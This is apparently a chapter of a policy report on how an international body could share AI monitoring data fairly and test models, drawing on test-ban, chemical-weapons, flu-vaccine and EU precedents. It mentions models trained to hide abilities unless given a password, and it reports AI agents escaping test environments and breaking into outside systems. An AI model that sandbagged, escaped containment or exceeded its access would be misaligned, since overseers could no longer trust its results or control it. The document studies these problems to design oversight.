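A monitoring body can give all its members the same data and still help some of them far more than others. Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people, signed the test-ban treaty on 7 July (United Nations, *Tonga*, 2026). This gave it the same right to recordings from the treaty's monitoring network as the United States, whose air force employs more than 1,100 people to look for nuclear explosions.

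The recordings are useful to Tonga. In January 2022 one of its volcanoes produced the most energetic volcanic explosion since Krakatau in 1883, and the network's ground, ocean and air sensors all recorded it (CTBTO, 2023). Tsunami warning centres in many countries use the network's data, and they can act on a recording without accusing anyone. But a government deciding whether to believe a charge like the American one against China needs seismologists who can tell a faint explosion from a faint earthquake.

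### What the test-ban record shows about access

The CTBTO publishes figures on which states can access its data. The table compares the figures from August 2023 with those in its *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025).

| | August 2023 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| States that had signed the treaty | 186 | 187 |
| Signatories with access to the data | 146 | 153 |
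| Signatories without access | 40 | 34 |
| Authorised users | About 1,760 | About 2,000 |
| Technical staff and station operators trained since 1999 | More than 11,500 | More than 12,700 |

Almost three decades after the treaty opened for signature, about one signatory in six still had no access. Their number fell by three a year, and at that pace the last would get access in about 2036.

Access also means only that somebody in the country has an account, and CTBTO acknowledges that some states with access make limited use of it. The reviewed bulletin had only 117 subscriptions in 2025, so at least 36 of the 153 states with access did not subscribe, though some of them may have downloaded it when they needed it.

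By 2025 the organisation had trained people from all 187 signatories, but 34 of those states could not see the data. Training individuals is evidently not enough to give a state a working National Data Centre (NDC). Trained people change jobs, and some governments never gave them an institution to work in.

In 2022 the secretariat started a programme called National Data Centres for All, aimed mainly at the poorest, landlocked and small island states. By the end of 2025, 13 states had created or reactivated accounts, 17 had set up or re-established a national data centre, and 19 had received computers and software, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Somalia and Latvia set up centres that year, and Yemen, Eswatini and the Solomon Islands were among those that got equipment. Some of these accounts and centres seem to have lapsed before the programme restored them, and they could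 lapse again.

These numbers measure what the secretariat delivered, not how many centres could correct the organisation's own measurements, as Koch did for the 2009 North Korean test. The secretariat is now studying how the new centres use the data and working on ways to measure whether its training is effective.

States without specialists also have less influence on the rules. The commission's working group on verification decides technical matters such as which screening tests to use. Mayhew and Höfter write in *Navigating the CTBTO* that its meetings last about ten days and draw large delegations, mostly of technical experts who live elsewhere. In 2025 a support programme brought in 16 experts from countries including Ghana, Bolivia and Madagascar. This gave their governments a seat, but one expert can't follow every subject that a large delegation covers.

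Richer states pay for most of the system, since CTBTO bases contributions on the United Nations scale. But the treaty makes each host country pay the running costs of its auxiliary seismic stations, which supplement the main seismic network. CTBTO describes this as a significant challenge for developing countries. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan help with the cost, and two Indonesian stations resumed operations in 2025. Some poorer countries therefore pay to produce recordings that other countries are better able to analyse.

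### What the United States has in addition

The American counterpart to an NDC is the Air Force Technical Applications Center (AFTAC) in Florida, which Arms Control Wonk calls an intelligence entity. According to the 16th Air Force's *Air Force Technical Applications Center*, a 2025 fact sheet, AFTAC has more than 3,600 sensors, 11 laboratories and aircraft that collect radioactive particles from the air. Its staff of more than 1,100 includes 74 people with doctorates. The whole secretariat in Vienna has nearly 300 staff, according to CTBTO (2026), and its network will have 337 facilities when complete. The facility count isn't directly comparable with AFTAC's sensor count, because a single facility can contain many sensors.

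AFTAC contributes six of its American seismic stations to the international network, and everyone can use their recordings. But it reports its own findings to American commanders. The United States therefore has nearly all the information that Tonga has, along with a much larger amount that Tonga can't see.

An explosion in Russia in August 2019 shows why separate sensors matter. After an accident at a military test site, several of the test-ban network's radioactivity stations nearby stopped transmitting, according to the disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace. States that relied on the shared data therefore lost some of it when they most needed it. Russia told the organisation that the accident was unrelated to its work, and maintained that sending data from national stations was voluntary. According to the air force, AFTAC's staff were the first to recognise what was probably the same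 explosion, and their analysis let the State Department expose Russia's conduct to other governments.

AFTAC also influences agencies that issue their own findings. The US Air Force describes AFTAC's analysis of trace samples as "foundational" to the IAEA's 2015 report on Iran's past nuclear work. That claim comes from the air force's own publicity, and the IAEA uses laboratories in several countries. But even a secretariat with the authority to assess depends on the strongest states if it needs their laboratories.

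### Four ways to profit from shared data

A state with better analysts can see more in the same recordings. Kitov's search of the recordings found far more possible events around Lop Nur on 22 June 2020 than the organisation's bulletin lists. For more than five years, every signatory with access had been able to examine the recordings behind the American accusation, but no other government had publicly drawn attention to the signal. Some may have noticed it and thought it unimportant, but a state without analysts could not have noticed it.

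Combining shared data with national technical means increases this advantage. The treaty allows it, AFTAC exists partly to do it, and national centres practise it. CTBTO's *2026 NDC Workshop*, due to open in Montevideo on 7 December, includes an exercise in which participants analyse an event using both the network's data and data obtained by national means, so a country without such means can do only part of it.

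A strong state can also choose which cases to make public. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic or Indian Ocean, the pattern that a nuclear explosion in the air produces. The government said nothing publicly until ABC News reported it a month later. A White House panel then concluded that the flash was probably not an explosion, but many specialists still disagree. In 2026 Washington gave a 2020 date for another country's alleged test while announcing that it would resume testing itself. Officials may have chosen the moment to justify American tests, but that is conjecture, and analysts may also have needed years to become confident.

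The fourth advantage is commercial or military insight unrelated to verification. For earthquake recordings, this is mostly conjecture. A state planning a secret test could study the bulletins to learn how small an explosion must be to stay out of them, though it could learn much the same from published research. The evidence from inspections is stronger. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The reports damaged the inspectors' claim to neutrality, although most inspectors had no part in the eavesdropping.

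The test-ban system is still a reasonable bargain for weaker states. Without the shared network, the United States would have its own monitoring agency, AFTAC, but Tonga would have only public earthquake data and what other governments chose to tell it. Shared data narrow the gap in knowledge, though a large one remains. The bargain is harder to defend when the weaker state has to hand over something valuable of its own.

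### Indonesia and the bird flu samples

By early 2007 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. Under a system run by the WHO, national laboratories sent virus samples free to a few reference laboratories in rich countries. Scientists there tracked how the virus was changing and prepared strains from which companies could make vaccines, which any country could in principle buy.

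Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without asking Indonesia. WHO guidance from 2005 had required reference laboratories to get a country's consent before passing on its samples. Factories could make enough vaccine for only a small part of the world's population, and rich countries were already reserving doses. Indonesia could expect to need the vaccine before most countries but get it after them, so it stopped sending samples.

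Critics, including the American diplomat Richard Holbrooke, argued that a country claiming ownership of a virus endangered everyone. Without fresh samples, scientists abroad could not tell whether the strain was becoming easier to catch, which put Indonesians at risk too. Supari also alleged that the United States could use the samples to make biological weapons, but did not produce convincing evidence. Her complaint about vaccines was much stronger, because commercial use had already happened.

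The dispute led to four years of negotiations, which produced the WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. Vaccine makers that receive samples must sign contracts and choose from a list of commitments, such as donating at least 10 per cent of the pandemic vaccine they make. Companies that use the laboratory network also together pay about $28 million a year, half of the network's estimated running costs.

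The framework covers only influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, and it was written mainly for physical samples. Genetic data have since become as valuable as samples. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus, and the American company Moderna used it to design a vaccine within days, without a sample. In November 2021 scientists in South Africa quickly told the world about the Omicron variant. Britain, the European Union and the United States responded by restricting travel from southern Africa, which harmed the countries that had shared first.

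The pandemic agreement of May 2025 tries to cover both samples and sequences. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of the vaccines, medicines and tests they produce. They would donate at least half of that and reserve the rest at affordable prices. The agreement left the terms of access, and much of what companies must do in return, to an annex. Negotiators had to submit the annex to the WHO's annual assembly in May 2026, and the agreement cannot open for signature until governments have adopted the annex. Benefit-sharing has thus been the hardest part of the treaty to finish, 19 years after Indonesia's refusal.

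### Who would be able to read AI data

In AI, the states that are best at analysing the data are also home to most of the companies that produce them. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in a worldwide sample of AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. The same year, University of Oxford researchers found that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. These figures are more than a year old and rest on incomplete records, but new construction has probably not changed which countries lead.

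Government expertise is just as concentrated. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. The European Union's AI Office had more than 125 people, many of them lawyers and policy officials. The international network of government AI institutes began with ten members, and Kenya was the only one from Africa.

METR's assessment of Anthropic took two and a half staff about eleven weeks, or roughly 0.6 of one person's working year. A government that wanted to study ten developers twice a year at that depth would need 20 × 0.6 = 12 specialists. Britain could spare that many, but Barbados would struggle to hire them. METR's staff also worked inside the company with its internal data, which no monitoring body could easily send to every member.

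The four advantages would carry over to AI, some of them in a stronger form:

| Advantage | What it could mean for AI data | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing more | Institutes that have tested models privately can work out how much capability a given amount of training compute produces | Good: the American and British institutes have tested models before release |
| Adding national means | A host government can question a company's staff or demand its records | Good in principle, since companies are subject to their home state's law |
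| Choosing cases | A government publishes tests of its rivals' models and keeps quiet about its own | Partial: the United States published unflattering tests of DeepSeek, but motives are disputed |
| Commercial or military insight | Chip logs reveal when a rival will finish its next model | Conjecture, though companies treat such data as valuable |

Anthropic redacted parts of METR's study to avoid helping competitors, which gives some support to the last row. A monitoring body that distributed such records to every government would also be giving them to the governments of the countries where those competitors are based.

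The states with the strongest analysts may therefore be the ones most reluctant to share AI data. The United States and China would each worry about what the other learned from its chip logs. In the flu dispute, the weaker party held the valuable material. With AI training data it would usually be the stronger party, which could refuse to share and lose little.

Poorer countries that supply incident reports would be in a position closer to Indonesia's. Suppose hospitals and banks in Kenya report thousands of cases in which AI systems gave dangerous advice or helped fraudsters. Developers in California and Hangzhou could use the reports to improve their products and then sell those products to Kenya. Nothing like this has caused a diplomatic dispute yet. But a body that relied on poorer states for incident reports and offered them nothing in return would give them a reason to stop reporting.

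### Why outsiders can check an earthquake more easily than a training run

A government without analysts is safer when many independent people can analyse the same event. Universities and geological surveys run thousands of seismic stations and put many of their recordings online. Outside seismologists helped correct the CIA's mistake over Novaya Zemlya in 1997. After North Korean tests, academics and think tanks published analyses before the organisation could brief its members. A small state could compare several of these analyses to see whether they agreed.

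A private training run leaves much less public evidence. Outsiders can use satellite pictures to estimate how much power a site could draw, but they cannot see which model the chips were training, or whether they were training anything. The main exception is a model with published weights, though outsiders can usually test it only after training ends.

If a state with strong analysts misread or misrepresented a chip log, other governments would have few ways to find out. Equal access to the log would therefore matter more than equal access to earthquake data, because the log might be the only check on that state's claims. The gap in analytic capacity between states would also matter more, because no university could make up for it using public data.

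### Remedies

The remedy most familiar to the test-ban organisation is training and equipment, and its experience suggests that they help slowly and need constant renewal. It held 24 training events in 2025 for about 560 people. Mayhew and Höfter report that members consistently call for regular, well-funded training of this kind. The commission nevertheless adopted a budget for 2026 and 2027 with no increase even for inflation, and the programme for new data centres depends partly on voluntary contributions from the European Union and Monaco, according to CTBTO's *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative*. An AI body would have to spend more to achieve the same result, because an AI evaluator trained in 2024 would already be out of date, whereas a seismologist trained in 2010 can still use most of what the course taught.

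Analysis on request is cheaper for weaker states because the secretariat's experts do the work. The test-ban treaty provides for such requests, and the International Data Centre is preparing software that compares a new event with similar past ones. But a government still needs some expertise to know when there is something to ask about. The answer would also go to every member, so a small country might hesitate to question a training run by a company from the state that buys most of its exports. An AI body could reduce both problems by letting groups of states ask together and by automatically running the same analysis on every training run above a certain size.

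Regional centres look more promising for AI than national ones. Jamaica's data centre for the test-ban treaty is an earthquake unit at the University of the West Indies, which many Caribbean countries already share. If each of the Caribbean Community's fifteen members paid for one AI specialist, a joint centre would have more than the twelve in the example above, while fifteen one-person offices could do very little. The members would have to agree on who ran the centre, and those that host AI data centres might want milder conclusions than the rest.

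Rules on how recipients may use the data worked in the flu case because the vaccine makers were identifiable companies that needed the samples and could sign contracts. Such rules would be much weaker against governments. A state could promise to use chip logs only for verification, but nobody could see what its intelligence service did with a copy. A better safeguard would be to keep the most sensitive records on the secretariat's computers and let members run their own analysis there. The test-ban treaty already allows a state to install its software at the treaty's data centre. Members would take away their results, after the secretariat had the chance to check them for copied records. This would protect the companies whose records are held, but it would do little for a government that has nobody to write the software.

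Cheaper analysis with AI tools could help governments that lack the capacity to analyse shared data. In 2025 the test-ban commission's working group approved a machine-learning program, NET-VISA, to propose the list of events that the organisation's analysts start from. Authorised users will also receive the program's list, so a small centre benefits from a better method without building it. Software could similarly read a chip log, convert it into operations and flag anything that looks odd, and a single official could ask it questions in plain language.

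The best general-purpose models come from the companies that the body would monitor. An official in Nairobi who used an American company's model to check whether that company had under-reported a training run would be relying on the company under suspicion. Models with published weights are safer, because the official can run them without the company's involvement, but they tend to be less capable, and their developers would also be monitored. A regional centre could give the same log to models from several rival developers and have a person investigate every disagreement, but it would still miss any mistake that all the models made.

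## Does the body need authority to test AI models itself?

Even a well-staffed regional centre can only analyse the evidence it receives, and developers produce most of the evidence about what their models can do. Suppose a company reports that its new model completed 10 of 100 hacking tasks, and a rival government announces that its own testers got the same model to complete 40. A monitoring body that cannot run tests could forward both reports and point out any disclosed differences in method. It could not find out which figure is a better measure of the model's abilities, and member states would probably believe whichever side they already trusted.

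The body would also depend on companies to report incidents in the first place. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the European Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a report the AI Act required after its models left their testing environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of a later OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

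Governments can repeat a disputed test themselves when a model's weights are published, as DeepSeek's are. Authority to test therefore matters mainly for closed models, and for any model before its release.

### What a tester has to see

Testers can work with three levels of access. The first is the public interface, which shows what a member of the public could do with the model today. The second is a version of the model without the filters and training that make it refuse dangerous requests. The third is internal material, such as training records, incident logs and models that the company uses but has not released.

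Suppose a model completes 2 of 100 hacking tasks through the public interface because it refuses most of the others. The testers can't tell whether it lacks the skill or is declining to use it. If they tested a version without safeguards, they might find that it completes 60. Both figures are correct, but a government worried about theft of the model needs the second. Neither figure shows whether the company has a stronger model that it has not released, which only internal data can reveal.

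### Four ways to get test results

A monitoring body could rely on other people's results, on joint tests by national institutes, on laboratories it has accredited, or on its own staff.

| Arrangement | Access it needs | Main cost | How a government could block it | Furthest step it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The body receives results only | None to the model | A few analysts and a standard reporting form | Forbid its companies to report, or let them choose what to report | Processed product |
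| National institutes test jointly | Public interface, plus the unguarded version if the company agrees | A skilled institute in each participating country | Withdraw its institute or limit what it shares | Characterisation, in the institutes' names |
| Accredited laboratories test for the body | Usually the unguarded version | At least two laboratories per model, and regular exams for them | Bar foreign laboratories, or dispute their accreditation | Characterisation, in the body's name |
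| The body's own staff test with guaranteed access | All three levels | Permanent specialists and secure computers | Refuse visas, access or money | Risk assessment, if members allow it |

Receiving test results from companies is the cheapest arrangement and the quickest to start. The shared repository that governments and companies agreed to create in Paris in November would work roughly this way. The secretariat could require companies to disclose their test methods and then tabulate the scores, but it could do little about a company that ran five tests and reported only the three most reassuring.

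Joint testing by national institutes gives governments more confidence in the figures, because several teams have worked on the same model. But these institutes have mostly relied on companies' consent to test their models. In August 2024, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release, but a company can let such an agreement lapse. The institutes also answer to their governments, which can decide what they test and publish. China was not among the ten founding members of the institutes' network, so if the rival government in the hacking example were Chinese, the network could not bring the two sets of testers together.

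Another model for joint work comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, explain that the commission's testing bodies review one another's work and that countries may not repeat one another's tests. This ban stops a government from using endless tests to keep out a competitor's products. For AI, it would also stop a government from checking a result it doubted, so the peer review seems more useful to copy than the ban.

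### Accredited laboratories and hidden control samples

When the OPCW investigates a suspected chemical attack, it sends portions of each sample to at least two designated laboratories, so that governments do not have to trust a single one. These are national or university laboratories that have passed its tests. The OPCW also sends control samples, some clean and some containing a chemical that its staff added, without telling the laboratories which are which. If a laboratory finds a poison in a clean sample, its other results are unreliable.

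To be designated, a laboratory has to do well in three successive exams, which the OPCW holds about twice a year. In each exam, it has 15 days to identify the relevant chemicals in a set of samples, and it fails if it reports one that isn't there. The test-ban treaty has a similar system, with a list of 16 laboratories that measure radioactivity. If a monitoring station collects a sample with several suspicious man-made isotopes, the secretariat has half of it sent to each of two laboratories.

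Governments can also use control samples to cast doubt on a result. In April 2018, after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of BZ, a different chemical weapon. The OPCW answered that the traces came from a control sample its own staff had prepared to check the laboratories. It could explain the finding because it had a record of what was in each sample.

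An AI body could examine laboratories in much the same way. Researchers have trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. A secretariat could give candidate laboratories one model with an ability hidden this way and a similar model without it. A laboratory would fail if it missed the ability in the first model or reported it in the second. This would test how well laboratories elicit a model's abilities, and differences in elicitation are one of the main reasons competent teams get different scores.

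Splitting the work is easier with AI than with chemicals, because two copies of a model are identical and a sample of soil is not. The secretariat could also use simple statistics to decide whether two laboratories really disagree. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of completing each task, and two laboratories each give it 100 tasks. The standard error of each score is:

√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100) ≈ 4.6 percentage points

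The standard error of the difference between the two scores is 4.6 × √2, or about 6.5 points, so the scores should fall within about 13 points of each other 95 per cent of the time. If one laboratory reports 22 per cent and the other 38, they probably did something differently, and the secretariat could send the model to a third laboratory. With 400 tasks each, this 13-point margin would shrink to about 6. Members could agree on this rule in advance, so the secretariat would not have to judge how dangerous the model was before ordering another test.

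Keeping laboratories blind is harder with AI models than with unlabelled chemical samples, because a model may state its own name or have a recognisable style. For tests through the public interface, the secretariat could open ordinary customer accounts so that the company did not know who was testing. Customers cannot get a version without safeguards, so the company would have to provide it, and could supply a weaker model than the one it sells. The secretariat could reduce this risk by requiring the company to register a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, then checking that the laboratory and the customers were using the same file.

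The home government could still overrule the body. In January 2025 the United States issued a rule restricting exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, then abandoned it in May. A similar rule could make it illegal for an American company to send its model to a laboratory in Switzerland. Testing on the company's own computers would avoid exporting the weights but would make the laboratory more dependent on the company.

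### When the body's own staff do the testing

The body's own testers could see internal data that laboratories working remotely would miss. The closest precedent is METR's study of Anthropic. Twenty such studies a year would take 12 specialists, or 24 if two accredited laboratories did each study separately, though national budgets could pay for many of the 24. Both figures are probably too low, because METR's staff did not test unreleased models.

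Whether a company has to admit testers matters more than who employs them. Even with its own staff, the body would depend on governments, as the IAEA's experience in Iran shows. An accredited laboratory with a legal right of access could settle more disputes than international staff who had to ask permission each time. The treaty creating an AI body could therefore let the secretariat order tests and have accredited laboratories run them.

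A body can also have the right to test without the right to judge, as the OPCW did before 2018. An AI body could report that a model without its safeguards completed 60 of 100 hacking tasks, and leave governments to decide whether that was too many.

### What the European Union can already do

The European Commission has a similar power, though only over companies in its market. *Article 92* lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its provider is complying with the law, but only if the information the office has already requested is insufficient. The office may also evaluate the most powerful models to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. It can appoint outside experts and fine a provider that refuses access.

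The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for access to a model's source code, its weights and the computers that host it, and for any access that the provider's own employees have. Officials can also require the provider to switch off logging of their activity. Otherwise, a company could read the test questions and train its next model to answer them.

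The regulation also protects the provider. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. Experts must keep what they see confidential, and the provider can object to an expert it considers unqualified or partial. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. An international secretariat would need similar rules, since a company that had no chance to reply would have good reason to reject the result.

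The power to evaluate models took effect on 2 August 2026, and the detailed regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Euronews reported in October that the Office had questioned the two companies about AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems, because the documents they had volunteered were not enough. These requests show that the Commission is willing to demand information. They are a step towards an evaluation but do not test a model, and it is too early to say how well the Commission's testing power works.

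A small staff and an unsettled legal question could limit the Office's power to test models. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the power took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawyers disagree about whether the Office can use its powers on a model that is still in testing and not yet on the European market. The Commission told Soares that providers' duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, thinks the question is open because the Act regulates products, and an unreleased model may not count as one. Treaty negotiators could avoid this dispute by basing the right to test on the training run rather than the sale.

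Europe's power comes from the size of its market. A Commission spokesman said in September that officials could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A company that refuses a test therefore risks losing European customers. An international secretariat would not control a market, so its members would have to impose the penalty for it.

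The European Commission is considering "embedded evaluation", in which outside evaluators work within a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. Its *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on the subject in January 2027. The questions include who should judge the evaluators' qualifications, when a company may redact their findings, and whether a report should say if the redactions affect its conclusions. METR faced the last two questions at Anthropic.

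American legislators are considering something similar in a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If it passed, the United States would have its own inspectors in the companies that an international body would most want to test. That could make American results more reliable, but the US government might also see less reason to admit other inspectors.

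### Certify states, or build on national institutes

Trager and colleagues would keep international testers out of most companies. They propose an International AI Organisation that sets minimum safety standards and certifies states rather than firms or models. Each state would license its own developers and data centres, and its regulator would oversee testing. The organisation would check whether the state had adopted the standards and could enforce them. Certified states would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states advanced chips.

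Aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines. If American regulators decide that a country's oversight falls short of the agency's standards, they can ban its airlines from flying to the United States, so the agency does not have to punish anyone itself.

Trager and colleagues give several reasons to copy this arrangement instead of the IAEA. International inspectors would probably spread the leading companies' secrets. National regulators can respond faster than the UN Security Council, where referrals become political. The treaty the IAEA verifies requires inspections only of states without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI inspectorate would mainly have to inspect the most powerful states. Smaller states that could not afford a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor their firms.

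Under certification, the organisation would have to judge governments instead of models. Refusing to certify the United States or China would mean finding a great power non-compliant. Certification would also leave the hacking dispute unresolved, because if the company's home regulator and the rival government's institute both met the standards, the organisation would certify both and still not know whether the model could complete 10 tasks or 40. The proposal would work better if accredited laboratories tested the models that regulators disagree about.

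Belfield would start with the network of national institutes and build an international agency in five phases:

1. The institutes test the leading models.
2. They share data, specialise and agree on good practice.
3. Governments turn that practice into common safeguards at AI summits.
4. The agency monitors whether companies follow the safeguards, first by comparing their published policies with independent findings and later through remote checks on chips.
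5. The agency tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

Belfield puts inspections last because states have often resisted them. The Soviet Union's objections held up arms control agreements during the Cold War, and in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect its trade secrets. The IAEA did not agree on a standard inspection agreement until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. Even in the final phase, Belfield suggests limiting inspectors to checking randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. They would not need to see how a company trained its model.

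This gradual approach is more realistic than founding an inspectorate at once, and the institutes have already begun its second phase through their joint exercises. But Belfield expects an agency of American allies without China to be more likely than one that includes it. Such an agency could make its members' tests more consistent, but China would have little reason to accept its results on Chinese models. Belfield also argues that testing would help resolve the disagreement over how dangerous AI is. The forecasting studies suggest it would resolve only part of it, since sceptics and concerned experts disagree about how society will respond as well as about the models.

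Belfield describes the choice between monitoring states and monitoring companies as a spectrum. In both proposals, national regulators do most of the early work, and they differ mainly on whether foreigners should eventually be able to check that work. Trager and colleagues themselves repeat a remark by Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared its inspections to those of a lift company. A notice saying the building's owner had inspected the lift would be less credible.

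### Objections to a testing body

Testing models itself would make the secretariat somewhat less neutral, because someone has to choose the tasks, and a list focused on cyberattacks would make some companies look worse than a list focused on biology would. Members could approve the protocol before anyone knew which models would do badly under it, much as the test-ban treaty's members approve its operational manual. The secretariat would then have fewer choices to make in each case. A company could still complain about the protocol, but it would have to explain why its government had accepted it. A body that only forwarded companies' results would have the same problem, because the companies would choose the tasks.

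The risk of leaking secrets depends on how much access testers have. Trager and colleagues identify two ways for secrets to leak: staff may learn about algorithms and training methods, and outsiders may steal the body's stored data. Many people believe that some states used the IAEA to acquire nuclear technology. Testers who use only an interface learn much less than testers who hold the weights or read training records. An AI body could therefore use interface tests for routine work and keep internal access for cases where those tests leave a serious question open. It could also limit sensitive material to a few staff, as the IAEA does with intelligence from governments. These precautions would not satisfy a government that expected a rival's spies among the inspectors, which is a good reason to prefer laboratories that the home state has agreed to in advance.

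The body would also need to keep some of its tests secret from the companies and from most of its own members. A good test of whether a model can help with biological weapons contains dangerous information, and a company that sees the questions can prepare for them. That secrecy would conflict with a rule giving all members equal access to everything, so members might have to accept full results without the full list of questions.

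AI companies pay specialists far more than international agencies pay inspectors, so a testing body would struggle to hire and keep them. It could borrow staff from national institutes, but this caused problems for the UN inspections in Iraq in the 1990s. Governments had lent many of the inspectors, and reports of American eavesdropping made it easy to question their loyalty. When the UN replaced that team in 1999, it made the new inspectors its own employees. Accrediting outside laboratories would be a compromise, because the laboratories would pay their own staff and the secretariat would need only enough experts to write the exams and compare the results. But a laboratory that earned most of its income from AI companies would not be independent, so the secretariat would need a rule at least as strict as the EU's check on contracts.

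Tests also go out of date. Trager and colleagues suggested in 2023 that states might license models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. The EU's limit is ten times higher and already looks dated. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider can answer regulators' concerns by saying it has switched to a different model. Few people might still be using the old model by the time two laboratories agreed about it.

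The OPCW's exam schedule would be too slow for AI. Three exams at six-month intervals take a year, and companies may release several models in that time. An AI body could instead examine laboratories every few weeks with newly prepared models, and accredit them for their skill at eliciting what models can do rather than their knowledge of particular tests. It would still need new tasks constantly. National institutes are better placed to write them than a small secretariat, provided they are willing to hand over their best tests before companies have seen them.

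## Should collecting data and assessing risk be done by different institutions?

Suppose two accredited laboratories agree that a model without its safeguards can complete 60 of 100 hacking tasks. Someone still has to tell governments how dangerous that is, and the body that ordered the tests may not be the best one to do it. The IAEA both collects information and draws conclusions from it, so a government that resents its conclusions can shut out its inspectors. If separate institutions did these jobs, the collector would publish no judgements that a government could punish it for, and the assessor could be blunt because governments could not retaliate by expelling its inspectors or cutting off its data.

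Even if different institutions collect data and assess risk, a government could block the assessments by withholding data from the collector. Governments therefore need a reason to keep supplying data even when they dispute the conclusions others draw from them. Climate science, food safety and American chemical regulation all separate the two jobs to some degree, and their records show how much protection this gives.

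### Weather data, climate reports and treaty talks

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency, coordinates the exchange of weather and climate observations among 193 states and territories. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the WMO and the UN Environment Programme set up in 1988, recruits scientists to assess published research and takes no measurements itself. Governments negotiate their response to the findings under a 1992 climate treaty.

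Countries have kept exchanging observations through a lot of political hostility. During the Cold War, the WMO's data-sharing system had world centres in both Washington and Moscow. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC and the climate treaty, but not the WMO. Supporters of separation would predict this, since his government disliked the IPCC's assessments, while the WMO collects data.

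But the stronger reason is probably that no country can forecast its weather a week ahead from its own stations alone, so each needs the others' readings every day. The United States doesn't need Chinese chip logs in the same way. Incident reports are closer to weather data, because a company that learns how a rival's AI agents escaped from a test can look for the same flaw in its own systems. Governments might therefore keep exchanging incident reports during a dispute that would stop them from exchanging training records.

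Commercial interests have also strained the international exchange of weather data. In the 1990s some European weather services began selling forecasts and did not want competitors to use their data for free. In 1995 WMO members agreed to exchange "essential" data free of charge, but let each other set conditions on the commercial use of the rest. An institution that collects AI data could similarly share incident reports freely and restrict the use of chip logs.

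The WMO hosts the secretariat of the IPCC, which does the assessing, in its own headquarters. It also publishes findings of its own, including a yearly report on the state of the climate and the announcement that 2024 was the warmest year on record, at about 1.55°C above the average for 1850 to 1900. This hasn't driven members away, perhaps because the WMO combines six datasets from different research groups, so a government that doubts the result can check it against any of them.

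### Line-by-line approval

Governments have much more influence over the IPCC's conclusions than over the WMO's measurements. The IPCC's scientists write long reports, and representatives of 195 governments then approve a summary for policymakers line by line. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) credits this procedure with making it easier to bring the findings into national and international policy. Governments also find it hard to disown the findings, because their delegates agreed to the wording. The drawbacks are that a full cycle of reports takes five to seven years, and that critics accuse the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of compromise.

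In April 2014, for example, delegates met in Berlin to approve a summary on how to reduce emissions. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained afterwards that governments had deleted about three quarters of the summary's text on that subject. They also removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, which might have affected their bargaining positions in the treaty talks. The deleted material stayed in the full report, whose chapters governments do not edit line by line, but few ministers read those chapters.

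Approving an IPCC summary did not commit governments to supporting the report in treaty talks. In October 2018 they approved the summary of an IPCC report on warming of 1.5°C. Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait blocked a sentence that would have "welcomed" the report. Governments have also disagreed about timing. At several meetings in 2024 and 2025 they failed to agree on whether the IPCC should finish its next reports in time for the treaty's 2028 review of progress.

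### Food additives

Food safety has a similar division of labour. Since 1956 the WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization have run an expert committee on food additives, whose members serve in a personal capacity. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the two agencies created in the early 1960s, sets international food standards, and its member governments can vote on them. These standards became more important in 1995, when the World Trade Organization began to use them as a benchmark in trade disputes.

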